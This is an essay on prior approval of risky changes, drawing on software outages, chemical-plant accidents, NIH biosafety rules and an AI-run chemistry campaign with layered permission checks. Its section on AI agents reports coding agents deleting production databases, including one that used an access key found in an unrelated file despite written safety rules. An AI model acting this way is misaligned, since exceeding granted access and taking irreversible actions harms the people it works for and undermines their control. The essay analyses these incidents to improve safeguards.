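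The eighth server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted shares and hadn't retested the rest, so the function could no longer detect when an order was complete. The server kept trading to fill orders that it had already filled.

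In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had no written procedure for releasing code to this system and did not require a second person to check the technician's work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed that one server had been missed and prevented the losses.

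This is good evidence for having a second reviewer, but the reviewer would have needed to look at the servers. The new code worked on the seven servers that had it, so a teammate who read only the pull request might well have approved it, and a board that saw only a form would probably have done no better. A program that compared the eight servers could have found the difference as well as a person could.

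Rolling back the software made the problem worse. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly. Marked orders were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Even a successful rollback would only have prevented further trades, because restoring old code couldn't cancel trades already completed with other firms.

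Knight had copied the code to a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the trading programme hadn't begun, so the servers presumably had no marked orders to process. Releasing a change in stages provides little protection if nobody uses the new function between stages.

Knight also missed chances to limit the losses. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened on 1 August, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. An automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss, even without a second reviewer.

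### TSB's single migration

Far more people approved the change at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group but still used Lloyds's computer systems. In April 2018, it moved most of its customer data and services in a single weekend to a new platform from a subsidiary of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), a decision by one of the bank's two UK regulators, describes the move as irreversible and sets out the approvals.

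- 10 April: TSB's board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that committed the bank to leaving its systems.
- 18 April: The board considered a 972-page memo on readiness and agreed to set up a sub-committee to authorise the migration.
- 19 April: The sub-committee gave a team of executives permission to begin.
- 20 April: The executives started moving the data.
- 22 April: The sub-committee authorised them to finish.

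TSB's board was due to consider the memo on 18 April. Reading it at two minutes a page would have taken more than 32 hours. The final report on how the platform performed under load arrived on the afternoon of 17 April, after the board had committed the bank to leaving Lloyds's systems.

The directors also did not know that TSB had tested only one of the new platform's two data centres. The centres ran at the same time so that services could continue if one failed, and TSB had planned to test them together. In the final weeks, the supplier proposed dropping the joint test, and TSB accepted. The IT department saw this as a technical matter, did not document the decision and never referred it to a higher committee. After the migration, errors in how the two centres worked together caused failures in the mobile app and internet banking.

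The data moved successfully, but the problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. TSB couldn't simply return to Lloyds's systems, probably in part because customers began making payments on the new platform, which soon made the old records out of date. The bank had to repair its services while customers were trying to use them. Its two regulators together fined it £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

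ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reports that the law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB, blamed the decision to move customers in a single event. According to Credit Strategy, the firm found that the directors had asked some pertinent questions but omitted certain "common sense challenges". TSB's chairman replied that the report didn't give the full picture.

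TSB had already postponed the migration from November 2017 because the work was behind schedule, so the board's approval was more than a formality. But directors could not weigh a risk that their staff had failed to recognise. The repeated approvals added little protection because they relied on largely the same information. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes would not have solved the problem, because this migration would still have gone to the board.

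Peer review alone could not have replaced the board either, because more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people worked on the new platform and no teammate could have understood all of it. Moving a small group of customers first would have given the directors evidence of how the platform behaved. Without that evidence, they had to rely on assurances.

TSB moved some functions early, and a few of these moves led to outages or slow recovery. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank treated these problems as expected dips in service and assumed the platform would mature in time. Early trials like these are useful only if a bad result can delay the next step.

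### CrowdStrike's small update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file of settings, not program code, that specified which suspicious behaviour the software should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal time as 05:27. In those 78 minutes the update crashed millions of Windows devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported.

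CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for these settings, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier settings had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never needed to read it. One of the new settings required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

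In its accounts, CrowdStrike does not describe anyone approving this particular update. The company relied on an automated validator, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier sets of settings. The validator was built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply 21 values. The stress test and the earlier settings had never used the 21st field in a way that could expose the fault, so their success was not evidence that the field worked.

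CrowdStrike's update process resembles a standard change, because one procedure covered many small updates. But CrowdStrike made the update available to every customer at once, and so gave up most of its chance to stop after the first failure.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't fix those that had already crashed. The security software loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again on restarting, before they could download a correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the installations were back online by 29 July, but their owners couldn't recover the lost working time.

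CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software gradually, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The small settings files did not go through these stages, presumably because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Testing on even a few machines would probably have revealed this fault, since an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain type of notification.

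The case is strong evidence against judging risk by the size of an edit. A reviewer also needs to know how many machines a change will reach before anyone can see its effects.

### A database deleted by an AI agent

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent destroyed the live systems of a separate course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains how he let this happen.

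Grigorev managed both projects with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it controls. He had changed computers and left this file behind, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files to his new computer, and the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

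The agent then proposed deleting everything through Terraform, saying this would be cleaner than removing each item separately. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let the command run. He had not noticed the change of file, so he believed he was permitting the removal of a few duplicates, but the command covered everything in the old file.

The deletion also removed all the backups that Grigorev could see. AWS found another copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev reports no permanent loss of data, but the platform was offline for a day, and he now pays about 10% more for cloud services because he upgraded his support plan.

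In a second case, in April, no one had approved the deletion. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was trying to fix a problem in a test system and found an access key in an unrelated file. Written safety rules did not prevent the deletion. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old copy and rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete.

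In a third case, in July, an agent wiped all 22 database tables of a developer's personal website, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The AI Incident Database records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The agent had run a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool erases a disposable database before making the comparison, but the agent had entered the live database in its place. Someone asked to approve a "comparison" could easily have agreed without realising that it would delete anything.

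In both Grigorev's case and the July case, the command's name was a poor guide to what it would do. A useful approval request would list the affected systems and data, and the software would have to refuse anything outside that list. Grigorev now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. This is safer, although he could still miss one dangerous line in a long plan.

### Making changes recoverable before approval

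Engineers can make many changes recoverable before anyone decides whether to approve them, for example by keeping backups outside the system that might fail. Railway stored some of PocketOS's backups with the original data, so a single command removed both from the customer's view. By contrast, the Australian pension fund UniSuper had backups with another provider when Google Cloud deleted the fund's systems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

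Engineers also need to test that they can restore a backup. Grigorev's system now creates a new database from the latest backup every night and counts the rows in one table. This check would reveal a backup that doesn't open, but it could miss damage in other tables. Even if a nightly backup is intact, restoring it can lose up to a day's work.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that people using Railway's website had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. The agent at PocketOS sent its request directly. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these requests.

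Engineers can release software that runs on many machines in stages, starting with a small test group. CrowdStrike now does this for new settings as well as for its main software, but the last customers to receive an update wait longer for protection against new attacks.

The test group has to be large enough for the fault to appear in it. A fault that affects every machine will appear on the first one. If a fault affects 1% of machines at random, the chance that it appears in a group of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in a group of 300 it is about 95%. Faults that take weeks to appear can go unnoticed even in a large group if the next stage begins too soon.

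Databases need a different method because restoring old code doesn't bring back data that the new code has deleted. Engineers can keep the old form of the data until they know the new form works. For example, a university that replaces its full-name field with separate fields for given and family names can keep the original field until it has confirmed that the new ones work.

1. Engineers add the two new fields and leave the old one in place.
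2. The software begins saving every new or edited name in both forms.
3. Engineers copy the existing names into the new fields and check the results.
4. The software starts reading the new fields but continues to update the old one.
5. After several weeks without problems, engineers delete the old field.

Until the fifth step, the university can go back to the old field without losing names that students have entered since the change began. A reviewer can therefore check the first four steps fairly lightly and examine the deletion closely. Working in steps takes longer than a single replacement, and the software must keep two versions of the same information consistent. But if the new fields can't represent some students' names properly, engineers will probably find out while the originals still exist.

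Software can help reviewers find the destructive step. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a new version of Prisma, a database management tool, that labels each operation as adding, widening, altering or destroying something. An older option let users accept all data loss in advance. The new version limits consent to the deletions listed in the current plan, and it will not run a planned migration if the database isn't in the expected starting state.

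Madden, who works for Prisma, acknowledges that the tool can't stop an agent with the database password from connecting directly. The labels also offer no protection if the agent can approve its own plan. They work best when the agent lacks permission to delete live data and a person or separate system controls that permission.

### Which safeguards work in a laboratory

Some of these safeguards have close counterparts in a laboratory, but most are weaker there because physical material is harder to copy than data.

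| Software safeguard | Laboratory counterpart | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Release to a few machines | Pilot run with a few samples or a small amount | A larger run may behave differently |
| Tested backup | Retained sample | The supply is limited, and testing uses some of it |
| Old database form kept until the new one works | Old and new methods run side by side | Requires enough material for both |
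| Delayed deletion | Used samples stored before disposal | Some materials deteriorate |
| Rollback | None for a completed reaction, injury or release | The earlier state no longer exists |

Pilot runs are probably the most useful of these. In the project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, robots prepared dozens of plates per round on average. Running one plate first could reveal a fault in the robot's dispensing before it spoiled the rest. But a pilot is less reliable when the full experiment is larger. A big vessel has less surface area relative to its volume than a small tube and loses heat more slowly, so a mixture that stays cool in the tube may overheat in the vessel. Pilots can also miss rare problems. If an accident happens in 1% of runs, ten pilot runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it.

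Retained samples protect against mistakes only while there is enough material. Suppose a laboratory has 10 millilitres of blood from a patient who can't give more. Keeping half allows a second attempt but leaves only half for the first. Testing whether the stored blood is still usable also uses some of it up, whereas engineers can copy a database before testing a backup.

Keeping the old version alongside the new one works better for methods than for materials. A laboratory can divide its samples between an old measurement method and a new one, then retire the old method once the results agree, but it can't keep a portion of a chemical in its original form while also reacting it.

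Like Knight's completed trades, and unlike a faulty web page, an injury or the release of an organism can't be undone. Stopping the equipment can only prevent further harm. The laboratory therefore has to limit the amount of dangerous material before the experiment starts, and use equipment that enforces the limit. Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but its systems didn't enforce it.

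## Approval before the act in chemical plants and biosafety committees

Regulators of chemical plants and biology laboratories have long dealt with irreversible harm. They require approval before certain kinds of work begin, and they have spent decades deciding which kinds. Once someone has assessed a set of limits, people can work within them without approval for each act, but they need new approval to go outside them.

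### What a chemical plant must assess before a change

The main US rule on preventing chemical disasters dates from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), issued by the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rule covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of certain flammable liquids. Few research laboratories hold that much.

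The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to have written procedures for "management of change". Before anyone changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, the employer must address five matters:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any revisions that the operating procedures need
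- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it.

The rule requires an analysis but lets the employer choose who approves a change, so it doesn't require a change-approval board. An employer could let a plant engineer approve a small change and send a large one to a committee.

The process also continues after approval. The employer must train the affected workers before the changed equipment starts up. If the change is large enough to alter the plant's safety documents, the employer must also confirm that the equipment matches its design before dangerous chemicals enter it. A similar check could have caught the server that Knight Capital missed.

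The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Suppose a gasket, the seal between two sections of pipe, wears out. If the specification calls for a certain material and pressure rating, a mechanic can replace it without a change review as long as the new gasket meets both requirements. A gasket of the same size in a different material counts as a change, even though it fits, because the chemical in the pipe might dissolve it.

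PDHonline, which offers training courses for engineers, explains that replacing a worn part with a similar one doesn't affect earlier safety studies or require new ones. If the part is a gasket, for example, someone has already assessed the pipe with that kind of gasket, and a second assessment would find the same thing. Exempting these replacements also saves reviewers' time, since a large plant replaces worn parts constantly.

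The exemption depends on a complete specification. If the specification omits a property that matters, a part can meet it and still be dangerous, much as CrowdStrike's faulty settings file passed its automated check.

Changes to staff can need review too. The loss of one engineer contributed to the best-known accident in this field. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter if I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article from the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on organisational changes. The firm reads it to mean that mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions can require review if they affect the dangerous process.

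### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the north of England, made an ingredient of nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through six large reactors in a row. In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor and took it out. To keep the plant running, they connected the fourth reactor to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

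The reactors stood at slightly different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. It was 20 inches wide and rested on scaffolding, and flexible joints called bellows connected it to the larger openings on each side. Staff had checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could withstand the pressure. They hadn't calculated how the pressure would push on a bent pipe between two flexible joints. Their only drawing was a full-size chalk sketch on the workshop floor.

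The plant ran this way for about two months. On 1 June 1974 the pipe gave way, and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, including everyone in the control room. It happened on a Saturday, and many more people would have been on the site on a weekday.

The official inquiry, which reported in 1975, blamed the temporary pipe. Engineers have since disputed exactly why it failed, but not that it lacked proper design work. The works engineer had left earlier in 1974 and the company hadn't yet replaced him, so nobody on site had the training to recognise the problem. The inquiry recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant.

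Another signature would have achieved little, though the case is often told as a lesson about missing approval. Managers knew about the pipe and wanted it, so a committee of those same managers would probably have approved it, much as TSB's directors approved a migration whose main weakness their staff hadn't recognised. The plant lacked a person who could do the calculation, and a rule that the plant must stay shut until someone had done it.

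The American rule came 18 years later and in another country, but it would have covered this change, because a bent pipe is not a replacement in kind for a reactor. Someone would have had to write down the technical basis for the change, and the missing calculation would have been hard to hide. The rule also requires a statement of how long a change will last, so "temporary" equipment gets a review too.

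The pipe's weakness depended on pressure and temperature, so the two months of normal running did not show that it was safe. A software team might reasonably have treated those months as a successful trial.

### A review after the fact at Geismar

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found a different failure at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two heat exchangers called reboilers used hot water to heat a mixture of propane and propylene. Originally both ran all the time, and a relief valve elsewhere in the system protected them from excess pressure. In 2001 the company installed valves that let staff shut off one reboiler while the other ran. Closing those valves cut the idle reboiler off from the relief valve.

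The board's 2016 report found that the company carried out its change review only after the new valves were in use. The reviewers missed the danger. A separate hazard study in 2006 identified it and recommended locking valves open, but the company never applied this properly to the idle reboiler. On 13 June 2013 a supervisor sent hot water to that reboiler, which contained trapped liquid propane. The liquid expanded and the reboiler burst within minutes, killing two workers.

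Reviewers may be tempted to approve a late review because the equipment already works and raising a problem means asking for a shutdown. The people who fill in the form may treat it as a record of a decision someone else made. This matters less for most software, because a team can review a change after release and still reverse it. At Geismar, a late review could still have prevented the accident, since the reboiler stood idle for long periods over the next 12 years, but the reviewers missed the hazard.

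The Flixborough accident showed the need to involve a competent engineer before making a change. Before the Geismar accident, the plant had a procedure, a form and later a correct warning, but people still needed to act on the warning.

### How the NIH Guidelines sort experiments

Biology laboratories must also choose which work needs approval before it starts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has had rules for nearly 50 years on recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which scientists have combined or made in a laboratory. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, if an institution receives NIH support for any research of this kind, the rules apply to all such research there, including projects that others fund.

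The current NIH Guidelines (2024) divide experiments into six categories. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) handles most reviews. It must have at least five members who together have the relevant expertise. At least two of them must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Members can't review projects they take part in.

Following one piece of DNA through the categories shows how they work. Suppose a scientist has a marker gene that makes cells glow, so they are easy to track.

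If the scientist uses one of the usual carriers to put the gene into *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, the work is exempt and doesn't have to be registered. If the scientist uses the same gene to create a glowing mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment, they must send the committee a registration document when the work begins. The committee reviews the project, but the scientist doesn't have to wait for the review before starting.

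The scientist needs the committee's approval before putting the gene into *Salmonella*, which can make people ill. The registration must state the DNA's source and function, the organism that will receive it, the protein it will produce and how the laboratory will contain the organism. The committee independently assesses the risk and containment. Putting the gene into a patient's cells and returning those cells to the patient also requires the committee's approval, along with every other permission that applies to research on people.

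The remaining two categories depend on what the gene does. Making bacteria that carry the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum toxin, requires approval from the committee and NIH's policy office. Giving a microbe resistance to a drug can require approval from the NIH director if the microbe isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control.

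| What the scientist does | What the Guidelines require |
|---|---|
| Puts a marker gene into *E. coli* K-12 | Nothing |
| Creates a low-containment mouse with the gene | Notice to the committee at the start |
| Puts the gene into *Salmonella* | Committee approval first |
| Puts the gene into a patient's cells and returns them | Committee approval and all other permissions first |
| Puts a potent toxin gene into bacteria | Approval from NIH's policy office and the committee first |
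| Makes a human pathogen resistant to an important drug | Approval from the NIH director and the committee first |

The level of review depends on which organism receives the DNA and whom it could reach. How much DNA the scientist changes matters little, since the marker gene is the same in the first four rows. Culture volume also matters, because the exemption for *E. coli* K-12 doesn't cover large-scale work, such as cultures of more than 10 litres. A scientist who moves the glowing bacteria from a flask to a 20-litre tank needs the committee to decide on containment, even though the bacteria are the same.

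An approval in the strictest category can cover a single experiment. In 2007 the director allowed Daniel Rockey and Walter Stamm to move a gene for tetracycline resistance from a pig pathogen into *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which infects people. Doctors use tetracycline-type drugs to treat chlamydia. The permission came with conditions and covered only those two scientists. Harlan Caldwell needed his own approval, which took effect in 2010, to introduce tetracycline resistance into one type of the same species.

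These decisions are slow by design. NIH must publish each proposal and allow at least 15 days for public comment. But under the Guidelines, the director no longer has to make a new decision if NIH's policy office finds that a proposal has no substantive differences from an approved one and that no new information affects its safety. So a decision about one experiment can become a precedent for similar ones.

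Sorting experiments by category also leaves the first classification to the scientist, who may get it wrong or have a reason to choose the easier route. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of the category to register the work.

### What NIH proposed in 2026

NIH plans to replace these Guidelines. It published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Under the draft, the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version (*Request for Comment*, 2026), so they can't begin before April 2027. The 2024 Guidelines still apply in December 2026.

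The draft would cover more hazards, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), but it would drop genetically modified plants. It would also reduce the six categories to three. The riskiest work would need approval from both NIH and the committee, and other work would need only the committee's approval. For lower-risk work, one member or a small group could approve on the committee's behalf. This is called delegated review, and it isn't permitted at present, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026).

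NIH says the draft would remove red tape from low-risk research, and it would for a scientist who now waits for a committee meeting to begin work with a fairly mild pathogen. But all three categories require approval before the work starts, so scientists could no longer give notice and start at once. The scientist with the glowing mouse would have to wait for someone's approval, though perhaps only for a day or two.

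It is less clear whether work with the glowing *E. coli* would need approval. The draft allows delegated review for genetically modified microbes from the lowest risk group, which suggests that some experiments that are now exempt would need approval. But the policy applies only to research with a "known or potential risk to human health", and a laboratory could argue that its harmless bacteria pose none. If NIH doesn't settle this in the final version, institutions will probably give different answers.

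Under the draft, an approval could also last at most three years, after which the scientist would have to submit a new registration for a full review. The committee or its delegate would have to approve any change that might affect the original safety assessment before the scientist makes it. Minor amendments could go to a delegate. The current Guidelines are worded more broadly, since they tell scientists to submit "any subsequent changes" to the protocols they cover.

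A separate US policy now prohibits federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* said in early September that projects identified as possibly of this kind would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared that the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

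That complaint applies to any system based on categories. A scientist who can't tell where a boundary lies may give up harmless work or carry out dangerous work without review. Lingenfelter (2026) adds in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that biology changes faster than the categories do, so that a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property. Under NIH's draft, reviewers of organisms that combine DNA from several sources should initially make the cautious assumption that each sequence will work as it did in its original host. They must also consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than its parts.

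### Changing an approved animal study

US rules on animal research are more detailed about changes to approved work. Each institution's animal care and use committee must approve a study before it begins, as well as any "significant" change to it. NIH's 2014 *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* sorts changes by who must review them.

| Change to an approved study | Who handles it |
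|---|---|
| More pain or a more invasive procedure, surgery that animals will now survive, a new species, a new aim or a new lead scientist | The committee, or a member it designates |
| A different anaesthetic, painkiller or experimental substance, an accepted method of euthanasia, or a different number of procedures | Staff and an authorised veterinarian, under a policy the committee has approved |
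| More animals | Staff, under a policy the committee has approved |
| Corrected typing errors, new contact details or most other changes of personnel | Staff |

Even the changes in the first row don't always require a meeting. The committee can let one or more designated members decide if every member has had the chance to call for review by the full committee and none has.

The second row is the most useful for thinking about experiments. Suppose a committee has approved a mouse study that uses a certain painkiller, and the drug runs out. The committee has already adopted a policy listing acceptable painkillers and doses, so the study can continue once a veterinarian confirms that one of them suits these mice. If the scientist wants a drug or dose outside the policy, the request goes back to the committee.

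Unlike a standard change in software, this arrangement has a veterinarian review each case, but the veterinarian answers a narrower question than the committee did. It also differs from letting the scientist decide, because the veterinarian has no stake in finishing the study.

### Whether prior review prevents harm

There is little direct evidence that committees like these make research safer. The best-studied are research ethics boards, known in the US as institutional review boards, which approve studies on people.

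*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of US boards. Most described how boards were organised, how they worked and how much their decisions varied, but did not examine whether participants were safer as a result. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) used a wider search and included 198 articles, which tended to focus on the structure of review and how long it took. None reported a controlled trial of any review procedure.

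Later work seems to have done more to confirm this gap than to fill it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the health department and the Food and Drug Administration convene experts to examine how to measure the boards' effectiveness. The office would probably not have recommended this if a good measure already existed.

In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) tested something close to the quality of committees' decisions. They had a second committee judge each of 150 proposals that animal committees at 50 US institutions had recently reviewed. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance. If approval depends so heavily on which committee reviews a proposal, at least some of the decisions must be poor. But committees could disagree about borderline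 proposals and still all stop the worst ones, and the study couldn't show whether they did.

Even with plenty of money, researchers would struggle to measure how review affects safety. Suppose serious accidents occur in 1 of every 10,000 experiments without review, and review halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 experiments with review and another 470,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have trouble finding enough unreviewed experiments, since the rules require review of nearly all risky work.

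The evidence from chemical plants has the opposite problem, because investigators describe in detail how a missing or careless review led to a disaster, but there is no investigation when a good review prevents one. Approval rates wouldn't show how well the reviews work, just as they didn't for the British banks' boards.

In a more practical study, researchers could plant known hazards in realistic proposals and compare how many a full committee, a single expert and a delegate find. Di Biase and colleagues did something like this with bugs in a computer game. The proposed study would show whether a committee finds more hazards than one knowledgeable person does, though not how many accidents review prevents. The comparison matters a great deal for how much reviewer time the system needs.

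NIH's draft could also produce better data. It would require institutions to publish all their incident reports, and would set up a national centre to collect information on accidents and near misses. Institutions could report near misses in confidence, and NIH would not use those reports against them unless someone had caught an infection or an organism had escaped into the environment. The centre will also need the total number of experiments, because without it a laboratory that reports honestly will look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

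For now, the case for prior review in these fields rests mainly on reasoning. Some harms can't be reversed, and cases like Flixborough show that a competent person could have recognised the hazard in time. That seems reason enough to keep reviewing the most dangerous work, but it is a much weaker reason to send everything to a committee. Reviewing harmless work takes the same time and effort and prevents almost no harm.

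### Where one approval ends

Under the chemical rule, the scope of an approval varies within the same plant. Engineers record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and operators can adjust the process within those limits without asking anyone. Running it hotter than the upper limit is a change that needs its own review. Welding near the process needs a permit each time, because sparks near flammable chemicals are dangerous however routine the repair. The permit must identify the object being welded and the dates of the work. Frequent work can therefore still need individual approval if each instance carries a serious risk.

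Biosafety committees similarly approve a project rather than each experiment. An approval specifies the organism, the inserted DNA and the containment, and the scientist can then run hundreds of experiments that fit the description. A different organism or a new source of DNA requires another approval. A person could approve an AI-run campaign of experiments within set limits in the same way.

Such limits work best when they refer to something measurable, such as a volume of 10 litres or a maximum pressure. An instrument can detect when a plant exceeds its pressure limit. NIH's draft would instead require new review when a change may alter the safety assessment. This vague wording can cover hazards that no one thought to list, but the first person to judge whether it applies is usually the scientist who wants to make the change.

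A series of small steps can also take a project far from what the reviewers had in mind, even if each step was within the rules. Expiry dates help with this. US chemical plants must update their hazard studies at least every five years, with a team that includes someone who has worked with that process. NIH's three-year limit would serve the same purpose. Both intervals suit work done at human speed. If a laboratory runs thousands of experiments a month, its work could drift just as far in a few weeks, so it would make more sense for its approvals to expire after a set number of experiments.

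## An AI-guided chemistry campaign approved as a whole

Liu and colleagues' chemistry system lets a researcher approve one measurement, a plate or a whole campaign. In November 2026, they published the results of a real campaign that a researcher approved once. An AI agent then submitted 20 measurements without asking again.

### What the approval covered

The goal of the campaign was to find the best way to turn p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye. The reaction needs an oxidant, and the agent proposed testing six oxidant systems at four strengths each. With four control samples, the design filled 28 wells on one plate. Chemists reviewed the design. People then mixed the chemicals by hand, left them to react for 16 hours, stopped the reactions and filtered the samples.

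The campaign covered only the analysis of finished samples. The agent chose which samples to run through the instrument, which separates each mixture by liquid chromatography and identifies its components by mass spectrometry. It also drafted the limits on the approval card, including the volume per injection and a maximum of 20 injections. The researcher approved the card and separately switched on the agent's permission to act.

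These limits kept the worst outcome small. Each injection used about 0.2 microlitres of sample, and the researchers later assumed in their simulations that each took 15 minutes. An agent that made 20 useless injections would therefore have wasted about five hours of instrument time and 4 microlitres of sample, from wells that held more than a millilitre each. The chemists had already reviewed the earlier decisions that could have hurt someone, such as which oxidants to mix and in what amounts. If an agent also chose the reactions, a card with the same limit of 20 could cover much more dangerous work.

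### How the software checked each request

The agent can't send commands to the instrument directly. Each request goes through a series of checks.

1. The agent's own software checks the emergency stop, the permission switch, the approved limits and the method.
2. A database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project, then opens a record for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument and checks the queue and the list of approved methods.
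4. The software checks whether the run has started properly.

If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can change its request. The agent can't approve a campaign, exceed the injection limit or edit the log of its own actions.

During the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One refusal stopped the agent from submitting an injection before the researcher had switched on its permission. Six stopped repeated calls or second requests for a well already in the queue, and two stopped the agent from creating a campaign that already existed. The other three came when the instrument was in use or its queue was full. These checks mostly saved time and avoided confusion. They could not have caught a dangerous experiment, because they test only whether a request is allowed and whether the instrument is free. Nobody used the emergency stop, which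 lets an injection already under way finish.

The limits were easier for a person to bypass. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record without a new approval. The campaign finished with exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But the software enforces whatever number is in the record, whether or not anyone approved it. Swedbank's controls had a similar gap, since none detected that a change had skipped the board.

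### What the agent found

The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed approval, someone would have had to stay available or the instrument would have stood idle. However, the researcher had already asked for every well, so the agent was choosing only the order and which wells to repeat, and approving a fixed list would have worked almost as well.

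The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as possible failed transfers, meaning too little of the sample had reached the instrument. People had added the same amount of a reference compound to every well, and its signal was missing from these two. Without this check, a failed transfer can look like an oxidant that doesn't work. A simple program could make the same check, and in later tests the researchers gave the agent a numerical threshold for it.

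The researchers also measured the dye signals with the instrument maker's software. The table gives the best result for each oxidant as a percentage of the strongest well.

| Oxidant | Agent's analysis | Instrument maker's software |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium permanganate | 100 | 100 |
| Oxone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| TEMPO with hypochlorite | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| TEMPOL with hypochlorite | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Ammonium persulfate | 1.1 | Not detected |
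| Hydrogen peroxide | 0.6 | Not detected |

Permanganate clearly ranked first by either method. The next three were too close to rank because the agent's figures had a relative uncertainty of about 13%. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a pure sample the team made separately gave the same signal. These are good checks on how the agent read the data, but both analyses used the same measurements, so neither could reveal a mistake in preparing the wells.

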